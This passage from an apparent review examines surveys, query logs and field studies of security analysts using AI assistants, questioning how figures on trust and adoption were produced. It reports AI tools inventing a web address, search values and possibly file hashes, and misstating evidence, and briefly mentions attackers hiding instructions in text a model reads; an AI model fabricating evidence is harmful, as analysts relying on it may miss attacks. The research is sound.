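| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Even the most trusted task, threat classification, was ticked by only 49% of respondents. The ticks don't measure how confident respondents were or whether they would let the software decide. Bromiley explains the ranking by saying that AI does well at structured classification and struggles with new situations that depend on context. Attribution depends heavily on context, so by that reasoning it should rank near the bottom, but the survey didn't list it. The figure for threat classification can't stand in for it, because labelling a file as ransomware is much easier than working out who sent it.

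Crowley's survey of SOCs found the highest rate of use, at 79%. Of its 444 respondents, 36% had made AI or machine learning a defined part of their SOC's operations, and 43% used it outside any defined workflow. The rest either worked where the tools were prohibited or didn't know.

Those options included no accurate answer for a SOC that doesn't use AI but hasn't banned it. Some people from such teams may have chosen "unknown", and others may have chosen "using" because they remembered a colleague with ChatGPT open. I doubt this accounts for much of the 79%, but it can only have raised the figure.

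Crowley concludes that people outside a defined workflow use AI without consistent validation. That may be true, but the survey question was about workflows. An analyst can check every answer carefully without a written procedure, and a defined workflow could mean accepting every verdict automatically. Crowley's warning that the biggest risk is "an analyst who trusts" a bad tool is a professional opinion that the survey didn't measure.

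### Higher figures from vendors

In 2025, Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence and an accompanying AI assistant, published much more positive results from a survey of over 520 people that did ask about CTI. According to its *New Report Sheds Light on the State of AI and Automation*, nearly 75% of organisations had moved beyond pilots to active use, at a time when SANS was finding little more than a third. At least 85% of implementations met or exceeded expectations for efficiency, and 86% of respondents expressed "high trust" in AI-generated output.

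Recorded Future has worded its 86% figure in two ways. The company first reported that 86% of respondents had "high trust" in the output, but *Beyond the Hype*, a later post, reports only that they "trust" it. Neither post includes the question or the possible answers. "High trust" is a fair description if respondents chose from five levels of trust and the company counted the top two. If it counted everyone who trusted the output at least somewhat, the 86% would include many people with serious doubts.

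It is also unclear how many respondents work with the output themselves. The posts call them "leaders", but Recorded Future's page for the report, *The State of AI + Automation in Threat Intelligence* (2025), describes them as "security executives and analysts". An executive who trusts AI output may see it only after an analyst has corrected it.

Despite this enthusiasm, a number of respondents had generative AI tools but used them very little or not at all, and many still did a lot of work by hand. In a separate survey of 615 people, Recorded Future's *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025), half of respondents ranked the difficulty of judging credibility or accuracy among their top three problems with their intelligence vendors. That question covered vendors' intelligence in general and was answered by different people, so the two results don't contradict each other. But someone who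 can't tell whether a vendor's report is accurate will also struggle to judge an AI summary of it.

Forrester Consulting's *Threat Intelligence Benchmark* (2025), which Google Cloud paid for, surveyed 1,541 people at director level or above in January and February 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisation trusted AI in threat intelligence with limited human oversight, 24% wanted some oversight, 15% wanted substantial oversight, and 3% didn't yet trust it.

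The same answers can be accurately reported as showing that 78% of organisations trust AI or that only 39% trust it without much supervision. The survey also found that 86% of respondents agreed their organisation must use AI to make better use of threat intelligence. This figure is easy to confuse with Recorded Future's 86%, but it does not measure trust, because respondents could agree and still distrust AI's answers.

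Cyware (2026), another vendor, surveyed just over 100 people at the RSA security conference. It found that 78% thought AI had improved threat intelligence operations "to some degree", which includes even slight improvement, and that 77% preferred tools that work under an analyst's oversight. People who attend a trade show full of AI products and agree to answer a vendor's questions aren't a good sample of working analysts.

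### Why the figures differ

The shares of organisations "using AI" run from 45% to 79%, but each survey counted something different.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute, CTI, 2026 | 401 security professionals | AI in the CTI programme | 45% | Seven security vendors |
| Bromiley, 2026 | 536 security and IT staff | AI in cybersecurity strategy | 78% | Backslash Security |
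| Crowley, 2026 | 444 security staff | AI or machine learning in the SOC | 79% | Horizon3.ai |
| Recorded Future, 2025 | Over 520 executives and analysts | AI and automation in CTI, beyond pilots | Nearly 75% | Recorded Future |

The gap between the first two rows is partly because Bromiley's survey included only people whose organisations were already implementing AI or planning to. Removing the 23% of organisations in the CTI survey that neither used AI nor reported a plan to raises its figure from 45% to 58%. That is still well below 78%, perhaps because an organisation can use AI in its SOC for years before its few CTI analysts do.

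Company size and region may explain some of the difference between the SANS and Recorded Future results. The organisations that Recorded Future classed as smaller had 1,000 to 5,000 employees, whereas nearly half of SANS's respondents in 2025 worked for organisations with no more than 1,000. Two-thirds of SANS's respondents worked for organisations with headquarters in the United States. In Recorded Future's survey, 15% of North American respondents had fully embedded AI throughout their threat intelligence work, about half the share in Asia or in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The effect of size is less certain than that of region, because Recorded Future's smaller organisations had the highest rate of use, at 87%.

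Seniority seems to affect some answers more than others. Bromiley put a few of the same questions to a separate group of 57 security leaders, who reported almost the same use of AI as the practitioners (76% against 78%). But 50% of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. With so few leaders, the true gap could be much smaller. It fits the idea that leaders know which products the company has bought but know less about daily practice, including how far analysts rely on the output. All of Forrester's respondents were directors or above, and 59% worked in IT departments, so their answers about trust are not first-hand reports from analysts.

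"AI" is also much broader than language models. Security products used machine learning to flag strange logins long before they included chatbots, and an SOC that relies on such a product could truthfully tell Crowley that it uses "AI/ML". A fifth of his respondents built their own tools with frameworks such as PyTorch, which people use for all kinds of machine learning. Recorded Future asked about "AI and automation", so a script that copies bad addresses into a blocklist might count. Of the figures above, the 56% for summaries and report writing is most likely to be about language models, because few other tools can write a report.

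Vendors sponsor the SANS surveys and use the results in their marketing. Flare says in its summary that AI has "crossed from experiment to operations", and SOCRadar ends its summary by promoting a server that connects language models to its platform. SANS also has a commercial interest, since it sells training. Crowley's report warns that analysts lack the expertise to challenge AI, and its last page advertises courses. The warning may still be right, but SANS's business made it likely to conclude that analysts need training.

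The authors' jobs also matter. Bromiley's report lists him at Prophet Security, which sells AI agents for SOCs, and his biography on the SANS website places him at LimaCharlie, another security vendor, yet he published the least flattering figures in this section. Brown and Sfakianakis are closer to the tools' users than to their vendors. Brown works at the Citizen Lab, a university research group, and Sfakianakis leads threat operations for the CTI team at the software company SAP and also runs a CTI consultancy.

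Forrester ran its survey double-blind, which normally means that respondents don't know who is paying and the client doesn't know who they are. This should reduce flattery, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of questions. One statement, which 81% agreed with, was that the respondent's organisation trusts AI in threat intelligence "from notable vendors only", a category that includes Google.

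### How trust and failures can rise together

In Bromiley's survey, the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Trust in AI nevertheless seems to have grown over the same year. The share who trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit rose from 27% to 47%, and the share who expected AI to replace existing security tools rose from 13% to 22%.

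The simplest explanation for trust and reported failures rising together is that teams used the assistant more. As an invented example, suppose a team consults its assistant 500 times in a year, and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading the team. The chance that the team is misled at least once is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The next year, the chance per answer falls to 1 in 2,000, so the team consults the assistant 2,000 times. The chance that it is misled at least once rises to 1 − 0.9995^2000, or about 63%. A team could therefore be right to trust each answer more in the year it first has a failure to report.

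Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor who comments in Bromiley's report, interprets the rise in much the same way. He thinks that teams are now using AI on a scale "where the cracks show", and that AI hasn't become worse.

Reports of shortcomings rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, but the share of users reporting them could have fallen. Bromiley doesn't state whether everyone answered that question or only people whose organisations used AI. If everyone answered, and only users could report a shortcoming, the share of users reporting one fell from 90% (45 of every 50) to 81% (63 of every 78). If only users answered, the share rose from 45% to 63%.

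Trusting a vendor to manage its own risks is also different from trusting its product's answer about a file. The same respondents named transparency and trust in AI's decisions as their main difficulty with the technology, at 40%, whereas a year earlier the main difficulty had been connecting it to other systems. A team may therefore sign a contract without an audit and still doubt the assistant's answers. Bromiley gives no 2025 figures for confidence in decisions made without human interaction, so his report doesn't show whether that kind of trust rose.

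If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% had seen AI mislead their team in the past year and were still confident in its threat classification without human involvement, because 65% and 49% add up to 114%. Their confidence may be sensible if the bad advice concerned an investigation, or if the team was misled on only two of ten thousand classifications. It may also be complacency, and the percentages can't distinguish the two.

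Checking also increases the number of errors respondents report, because it uncovers errors they would otherwise miss. One respondent told Bromiley that the team treats its AI as "a digital intern" and checks its work. Such a team might catch fifteen mistakes in a year, tick "11–20", and have good reason to trust the output that passes its checks. Carl, who accepts everything his assistant tells him, would tick "never" unless somebody else found his mistakes.

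## Query logs and studies inside working teams

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report, while query logs record what analysts typed. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 at eSentire, a Canadian company that monitors other organisations' networks. Few of the 45 had intelligence duties, either one or six. The paper's table of roles says that its one "incident handler" attributes attacks and its six "threat analysts" manage incidents, but the two descriptions were probably swapped, which would make the number six.

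### What eSentire's analysts asked

eSentire announced the pilot on Slack, and analysts volunteered. They reached GPT-4 through a web page that had no connection to their security tools. The model couldn't search the internet or look anything up in eSentire's systems, so it had only its training and whatever the analyst pasted in. Company rules kept confidential data out. The analysts knew that eSentire was logging their questions.

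Three researchers labelled the queries by wording, subject and the task behind them. To test their agreement, all three separately labelled the same 310 queries. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for task and 0.90 for wording. They then divided up the remaining queries and checked each other's work, so the counts of what analysts asked are fairly reliable.

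| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Tools, software and systems | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Attacks, security and threat intelligence | 141 | 5% |
| Everything else | 512 | 17% |

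Attackers often write commands as one dense line of text, sometimes scrambled to hide its purpose. The SOC analyst at the freight company could paste in the command that the clerk's PDF ran and ask what it does, which is quicker than looking up each part. The most common wording for editing requests was "Make this better", usually for a description of an incident or an alert.

About 70% of exchanges consisted of a single question. These one-off questions made up 41% of all queries, and the rest formed 532 conversations, more than half of which had only two questions.

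Use was also uneven. The researchers classed 34 of the 45 analysts as light users and ten as moderate users, while one person sent roughly 600 queries. Leaving out the heaviest users didn't change the order of the most common tasks. Monthly users rose from 4 in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, and daily queries rose from fewer than 10 to more than 30, which was still little more than one a day for each active analyst.

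Thirteen analysts stopped using the model after a month or two. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two analysts who stayed longer also ran into apparent errors but kept using it. It is impossible to tell from the log why anyone stopped, because an analyst who lost faith in the model looks the same there as one who changed shifts or jobs.

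Analysts sent slightly fewer queries about threat intelligence than greetings, thanks and questions about the model. Within that small group, the most common task was understanding an attack (24 queries), followed by trojans (7). Analysts were mostly asking what something is, which a textbook could also answer. In a separate category, they asked 13 times for reports or papers to support a point. GPT-4 may well have invented some of the references, though the study didn't check.

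The low share is weak evidence of what CTI analysts would ask today, because few of the participants worked in CTI and the model had no information about recent attacks. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current agent can run the searches that these analysts had to do themselves.

A second paper on the same company gives similar results. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2024) used software to group 3,787 eSentire interactions by content. The largest group, command-line analysis, made up 40% of the 2,588 interactions that ended up in one of six groups, or 28% of all 3,787. That is close to the 31% from the hand-labelled queries, but it is weak confirmation because Lochner is an author of both papers and the data presumably overlap. The dates are also unclear, because the paper describes ten months of use but places them between October 2023 and February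 2024, a span of five months.

### Did the analysts keep the decision?

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept their authority to decide. Their main evidence is that analysts asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", in only about 4% of queries. In announcing the result, CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency behind the study, said the model helps with routine tasks "while leaving judgement calls to the human expert".

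The researchers labelled what analysts asked but not what GPT-4 answered, and they had no record of whether an analyst accepted an answer or how she closed the case. This matters because the model often gave more than the analyst had requested. When asked to explain a command, it tended to also point out suspicious behaviour, describe the risks and recommend what to do next. Suppose the freight company's SOC analyst asks what a command does, and the model adds that malware often uses it. If she escalates the alert for that reason, the model has influenced her decision, but the log contains only a request for an explanation.

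The set-up also discouraged people from asking for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the alert, the user's history or the rest of the network, so a sensible analyst would have asked it about the command and judged the case herself. She might gladly accept a verdict from a tool that had access to all of this. The logging may also have discouraged these requests, since few people want their employer to read that they asked a chatbot to make a judgment for them.

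The share of queries that ask for a verdict, 4%, may also understate the share of decisions the assistant influences. In an extreme case, an analyst who asked 24 other questions about each incident and then "is it malicious?" would be using the assistant to help decide every case, though only 4% of the queries asked for a verdict. The eSentire exchanges were too short for that to be common. But among the command queries, all the explicit requests for a verdict came from seven analysts, who may have relied on the answers a good deal.

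The log contains some evidence of checking, as one analyst wrote back to the model that "I can't find any information to verify" a particular claim. Most checking would not appear in the log. The study therefore supports only the claim that these analysts seldom asked this model for a verdict, which is narrower than the claim in the press release. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and an analysis of analysts' own experiences, which might show what they did with the answers.

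### Tools that researchers built with a SOC

In the second half of 2025, two PhD students joined the security team of a multinational company for six months. They watched the team through video calls and shared screens, because everyone worked remotely, and took on some of its tasks. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 participants, including SOC analysts, their managers and staff who look for weaknesses in the company's systems, but doesn't identify any of them as CTI analysts. The students built three tools with the team and ran the models on the company's own servers, because analysts weren't allowed to put alerts into ChatGPT.

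The first version of the query builder was supposed to turn plain-English requests into searches of the security logs, but nearly all of its examples came from the vendor's website and had little to do with the team's work. It also had no good way to take in the details of an alert, so it filled parts of the search with generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. Invented values are particularly dangerous in a search because the search may still run without errors. If the tool makes up a username, the search may find nothing, and an analyst who doesn't notice the name will conclude that nothing happened.

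The students added a separate box for log data, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute examples from their own investigations. Use then increased, and one analyst thought the tool seemed better than the vendor's own AI query builder. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to having developed the tool with its users. That is plausible, but the director had also visibly supported the tool, and the study can't separate the two effects.

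Another tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security system. To do this well, it had to query internal systems without a person starting each step, which the company's AI governance team hadn't approved by the end of the study. Analysts kept using a slow version that needed manual work. The company's rules and hardware prevented wider adoption, which had little to do with whether analysts trusted the tool.

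The third tool drafted an account of what happened in an incident, how, and why. Its prompt instructed the model to reuse the evidence it was given and to write "Not available in provided data" for anything missing. The draft also listed its assumptions and the gaps in the data. These instructions are also useful for CTI because they give the analyst a list of things to find out. However, the model may not follow them, and analysts still asked for more guardrails on the output after the second demonstration.

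Hahn and colleagues describe analysts moving from scepticism to regular but selective use. The analysts treated the output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took more time than the tool saved. The paper gives no figures for how many outputs they checked or rejected, or how many errors they found.

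Two comments suggest that the people who benefit most from an assistant may find its answers hardest to check. A new recruit said, "I start my investigation with this to get an approach", and recommended the tool for training others. Another analyst said that it "helps with things I don't know". Both are good reasons to use an assistant, but somebody who doesn't know a subject will find it hard to notice a plausible mistake about it. Participants had also often helped build the tools and were speaking to the people who built them, so they may have kept some criticism to themselves.

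### A companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on what analysts accepted, though only for SOC work. Two PhD students worked for 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where most analysts are students. They built an agent, which they call a companion, and offered it to the more experienced analysts in the last four months. Six people used it on the study's 108 tickets, each of which records one alert, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

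An alert might report that a university computer contacted a suspicious address. The companion looks up the address in threat intelligence services, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, and traces the computer to its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst can question the companion and edit or ignore the draft, but remains responsible for closing the ticket. The companion can read data but can't change anything in the SOC's systems.

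Analysts processed only three tickets with the companion in the first four weeks, or 1.4% of the total. The companion reported the results of its lookups as text, and analysts didn't want to rely on the text even when it was correct. One of them repeated every lookup by hand, which defeated the tool's purpose. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each web page behind a lookup and attach it to the draft. The companion's share of tickets rose to 48% in the last four weeks.

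The screenshots probably helped a lot, since analysts kept at least some of them in 90% of later tickets. But the researchers also improved the layout of the draft, analysts wrote their own instructions for it, and people had more time to get used to the tool. Only three tickets came from before the change, so a comparison of the two periods can't be precise.

Because this model could produce only text, a screenshot proves that the lookup took place and returned that page, but not that the page is relevant to the case. In one ticket, the alert linked to a page about known malware as background reading. The companion looked up the malware and wrote as though it had found it on the university's computer. A screenshot of the malware's page would have been genuine even though the conclusion was wrong. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

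Analysts used at least part of the companion's text in 91% of closing reports. They kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. The paper's totals also allow a comparison of the verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| **Uncertain** (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| **Malicious** (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

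Banstola and colleagues find the disagreements somewhat reassuring because they suggest that analysts read the drafts and judged for themselves. But in 34 of the 36 disagreements, the analyst chose a less serious verdict than the companion's, and no analyst overturned a benign verdict. Many of these decisions were surely right. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign came from the same alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at this university often use the service, but the companion didn't have that information.

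Analysts also save work by downgrading an alert, but have to investigate further if they doubt a benign verdict, so the pattern could reflect good local knowledge, a wish to close tickets, or both. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But a missed threat would be among those verdicts, and nobody independently reworked the tickets to look for one.

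Analysts seldom questioned the companion. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent it no message after the opening request, though they may have checked its answers by reading its search results without comment. In one ticket, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst asked where it came from and discovered that the companion had made it up. The researchers recorded no other invention of this kind. That one analyst caught it is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that analysts in general "maintained vigilance".

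The figures for reused text need similar care. The median draft scored 96.7% on a scale of textual similarity, but a report written from scratch about the same alert would score around 50%. Drafts produced under an analyst's own instructions had a median of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. People keep more of a report that is already in their preferred style. The instructions may also have improved the investigations, but the similarity score doesn't measure that.

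Before they had the companion, the three main users estimated how long tickets took by hand. Two of them closed tickets faster with it. One had a median of about 8 minutes against an estimate of 15, and the other had a median of about 10 minutes against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third had a median of 21 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The researchers put the time saving at 30–50%, a figure that relies heavily on the analysts' own estimates.

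By the last two weeks, one analyst was saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," a large change from the first month. The Companion was still an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if managers approved it. Approval could easily reduce checking, because an analyst might assume that somebody else had already tested the output.

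The two embedded studies aren't fully independent, because Xinming Ou and Daniel Lende co-wrote both. They also co-wrote a paper by Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), which reports lessons from a preliminary case study in a SOC. In the embedded studies, members of the research team built the tools and then judged how well people received them. Other groups might find less enthusiasm, especially for a product that comes without the help of two PhD students.

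### Microsoft's agent for threat research

For dedicated CTI work, the most detailed case comes from Microsoft. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, describe the Threat Research Agent, which the company's own CTI analysts use to turn public articles about attacks into reports for customers. The analysts said that one article typically takes several hours to analyse. The work goes through these steps:

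1. Software collects articles, and triage rejects those with nothing useful about a threat. The rest get a priority from 1 to 5.
2. For each accepted article, the agent writes search queries and looks for more material on Bing, on Google and in private databases.
3. A language model filters the links for relevance, and another step assesses what they contain.
4. The agent drafts a report on the cause of the incident, the suspected attacker, the techniques and indicators, and possible defences, with citations.
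5. Software checks technical details against outside sources, for example by looking up a file's hash in VirusTotal.
6. Analysts review the draft, correct it and suggest further research. The team uses their comments to improve the agent's instructions.

People do most of their checking at the end, with the sources beside the draft. Triage happens much earlier, and articles rejected at that stage drop out of the workflow. Chen and colleagues tested language models on triage using 488 articles that experts had already sorted. The reported scores imply that about 99 were worth keeping. GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, kept 98 of them along with 175 that it should have rejected. Keeping an irrelevant article wastes some reading time, but rejecting a relevant one is worse because the reviewer never sees it. o3-mini kept fewer irrelevant articles but missed nine relevant ones. Both models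 are now old, so current ones may do better.

The VirusTotal check works best for threats that somebody has already reported. One of the agent's drafts covered attacks on Ivanti's software for remote access to company networks. It listed four file hashes, one marked as verified and three as missing from VirusTotal. The agent might have invented a missing hash, or the hash might belong to new malware, which customers most need to know about. The marks are useful because they show the reviewer which three hashes she must trace back to the original report.

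Matching behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK techniques was much less reliable. In the benchmark, the best version of the agent got 42% of the techniques it listed right, and it found only 16% of those on the experts' list. The Ivanti draft gives "high" confidence to a technique for attacking programs on a user's computer, such as a browser, although the flaw was in a server. A reviewer who checked only the "medium" entries to save time would miss this error.

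A reviewer said that the Ivanti attackers could have been Silk Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, but "it was only medium confidence", and thought the agent "did a great job of articulating that". According to the draft, Mandiant suspects two China-linked groups, UNC5337 and UNC5221. The draft doesn't mention Silk Typhoon or give a confidence level for either suspect. "Suspects" fairly expresses doubt, but it is less exact than "medium confidence". The reviewer had just published an article on the same attacks and could supply the missing judgement from memory, but a colleague new to the case would have had only the draft and its links.

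In a case with an unconfirmed overlap between groups, one reviewer wrote that the agent had pulled in "too much". In another case, about hijacked internet routers, the agent pleasantly surprised the reviewer by reporting that many of the devices had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password. Although agents can cause omissions, this one caught a detail that the reviewer had not picked up from several articles on the case.

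Chen and colleagues' figures for the agent's benefits also need checking. In the main text, they write that it raised the precision of extracted indicators (the share that are correct) by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of about 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's gain was 2.6 points, so the larger figure may come from a misplaced decimal point. They also don't count how many drafts reviewers corrected or rejected in daily work, which would be the best measure of how much the last step catches.

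### From a chat window into the workflow

When an analyst uses a separate chat window, she chooses what to give the model. She has to find a command before she can paste it in, and she usually knows which alert it came from and what else was happening on the computer. The university companion and Microsoft's agent gather the material themselves, which saves her a lot of copying between browser tabs but leaves the choice of evidence to the software.

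eSentire's analysts had to ask GPT-4 whether something was malicious and seldom did, whereas the university's companion drafted a verdict for every ticket unprompted. Counting requests therefore can't show who makes the decision when a system offers verdicts unprompted. Singh and colleagues recommend that investigation tools show evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious". The companion supplied both evidence and a verdict, and analysts kept the evidence more often. That fits the recommendation, but only a comparison with a version that gave no verdict could show whether the label had influenced them.

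Some integration is possible without going that far. Lochner and Keplinger suggest a menu that explains a command when the analyst right-clicks on it in her usual security software. She would still choose the command and decide what it means for the case, but she wouldn't have to switch to another window. For a CTI analyst, the equivalent might be a button that finds the original source of a claim in a vendor's report.

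Building the assistant into the workflow can make its claims easier to check, because the software can show a screenshot or a VirusTotal result next to the claim. It also gives managers and researchers a better record. At eSentire, the record ended with the analyst's question, but the university researchers could compare each draft with the report the analyst filed. A CTI team could do the same with attributions and count how often its analysts change the suspect or the confidence level.

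A poor answer in a chat window usually affects one question, but the companion misjudged the same kind of harmless alert 15 times because it lacked one fact about student life. An analyst could fix this by adding an instruction that such connections are normal at this university. The companion would then stop questioning students' harmless connections, but it might also stop questioning those of an attacker who uses the same service, as a group named in the alert text does.

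## Interviews and forum discussions about trust

Researchers can often tell from logs that an analyst rejected an answer, but seldom why. To learn the reasons, they have to ask analysts or read analysts' discussions with each other. Only two of the studies that use these methods concern CTI, and both are small.

### People who work with threat intelligence

Vasan and colleagues asked 18 CTI practitioners 11 multiple-choice questions about how they work, what obstacles they face and where AI might help. Participants could choose several options or write their own. Eight of the 18 had more than five years' experience in security.

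Only three of the 18 respondents ticked language models as a main way of turning logs into intelligence, while 15 ticked scripts and 13 ticked manual analysis. Most wanted AI to take over the tedious steps but doubted that it could. Fifteen wanted help with filtering noisy logs, but 16 questioned whether AI could filter raw logs reliably, so at least 13 must have ticked both. Fourteen wanted AI to find and remove private information before they share a report, and 14 lacked confidence that AI would handle sharing correctly.

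Few of the 18 used language models for this work, so these doubts may be mostly predictions. The option about filtering logs gave examples of mistakes that AI could make, which may have led more people to tick it. A tick could also mean anything from a mild worry to a refusal to use the tool.

Vasan and colleagues also tested how well three models remove private details. When the prompt put the victim's privacy first, the models found nearly every identifying detail the researchers had planted in incident reports. That is better than many of the practitioners seem to expect, though one missed company name can be enough to identify a victim. The model also has to read the private details before it can remove them, and 13 of the 18 practitioners named data privacy as a hurdle to using AI. One of the three models can run on an organisation's own computers, which would avoid sending the report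 to an outside company.

For the other CTI study, *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric interviewed four people at banks and two at consultancies in early 2025, then collected 14 survey responses, mostly from the financial and IT sectors. The respondents were mainly heads of security and information security officers, and none gave their job as CTI analyst.

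Seven of the 14 called human trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, and four more called it a significant one. Karaosman and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards AI. But a head of security could also call trust a challenge because her staff trust the software too much, and the figures don't distinguish between too little trust and too much.

Eight of the 14 interviewees used AI tools every day, according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives the same 57% as the share who used AI infrequently. These tools were for security in general, and the interviewees described little more than experiments in CTI. One team leader had evaluated vendors' AI features, but his analysts still relied on fixed rules because they couldn't depend on output without seeing how the AI produced it. A consultant said that banks often get AI features bundled with other products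 and leave many of them switched off. Much of the distrust at these banks may therefore come from people who have never used the tools long enough to learn how often they are wrong.

Some of it does come from experience. One security officer said that when a model produces alerts nobody can explain, "people stop paying attention to it". The officer seems to be describing older machine learning, which may flag a login without giving a reason. A language model will always give a reason if someone asks, so a team that trusts any tool that gives reasons would trust a language model too easily.

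### What security staff hand over

There is much more material on SOC work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. Each interviewee listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design, which should have tempered some of their enthusiasm.

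Almost all the interviewees found language models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the task they discussed that was closest to CTI work. They also rated the models highly for report writing. One engineer was unsure during the interview whether drafted reports would be good enough for customers, but later wrote to say that the SOC now used them in production. Most interviewees rejected the models for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

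Near the end of each interview, the interviewees rated five risks, and they almost always rated over-reliance highest. SOC staff used to complain mainly about false alarms, but these interviewees feared that an analyst would believe a model's wrong answer and miss an attack. However, the researchers had put over-reliance on the list and defined it, so the ratings show only that it worried interviewees more than the other four risks, not that they would have named it first themselves. Without being asked, interviewees brought up attacks on the model itself, such as instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read.

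Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations rather than questioning people directly. The posts date from December 2022 to 2025, and nearly all come from one large cybersecurity forum on the site. The researchers counted the opinions in them by topic.

| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
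| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The table shows what people complain about, but the very poor reliability score of 3 to 55 is weak evidence of how often the tools fail. People tend to mention reliability when something has failed. Someone whose assistant correctly explained a log would probably praise what it can do, and that post would count in the first row.

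Opinions also differed by product. ChatGPT had 38 positive mentions and 27 negative, while Microsoft Security Copilot had 8 positive and 25 negative. One person thought even minimal use of Security Copilot could cost as much as a full-time employee. Microsoft has since included it in some business licences, so that complaint may be out of date for many customers.

Sorting alerts and responding to incidents dominated the discussion of possible uses. But among posts about uses people had adopted, 28% concerned scripts and queries, 26% reports, 18% alerts and incidents, and only 6% threat analysis. Eleven posts mentioned threat intelligence briefings. One poster described having ChatGPT summarise articles to leave more time to look for signs of attackers.

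The next table shows what people in these four studies say they do with the output for each task. "Accept" means they describe using the output and don't mention checking it, though they may still do so. An empty cell means none of the four studies covers the point.

| Task | Accept | Check | Refuse | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | Thurner and colleagues: almost all find summaries of threat intelligence helpful | | | There is too much to read, and language models suit the task |
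| **Translation between languages** | | | | |
| **Extraction** | | Nath and colleagues: one analyst reviews the details a model pulls from alerts | | Vasan and colleagues: most doubt that AI can filter raw logs reliably |
| **Query writing** | Thurner and colleagues: one head of security lets the log-search system write queries | Nath and colleagues: one person had to correct search patterns for firewall rules | | It saves time, but general chatbots often get queries wrong |
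| **Severity of alerts** | Nath and colleagues: one team has a model assess low-impact alerts and looks only at the outliers | Thurner and colleagues: most want help with sorting alerts but not automation | Karaosman and colleagues: one bank's analysts keep to fixed rules | Missed attacks are costly, and models lack local context |
| **Attribution** | | | | |
| **Action** | Nath and colleagues: five posts describe full automation | Nath and colleagues: some teams approve each action first | Thurner and colleagues: one analyst considers automated action too risky | Some actions are easy to undo, but a person must answer for mistakes |

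The attribution row is empty, although it matters most to the freight company's analyst. The severity row is a poor guide to what belongs there, even though both tasks require judgement, because an analyst usually gets some feedback on alerts and can learn from it how far to trust a model's severity ratings. She can seldom do this with attributions.

### The reasons people give

Security staff give much the same reasons in all four studies. Hahn and colleagues report a similar pattern in earlier research, in which experts were willing to give AI repetitive work but worried about trust, transparency, data protection and determinism (whether the same input always produces the same output).

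**Ease of checking** probably explains much of the table. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt the models for scripts and reports because they control these tasks and can verify the result. An analyst can run a script and see whether it works. Running a query is a weaker test, because a query can run without errors and still be wrong. The head of security in the table praised automatic queries because "I don't need any technical knowledge", but a person needs that knowledge to notice a bad query.

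Checking also takes time. In one Reddit post, a team reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting its language-model system as dealing with incidents. A team in that position can drop the tool or check its output less carefully, and checking less carefully is much easier to do without anyone noticing.

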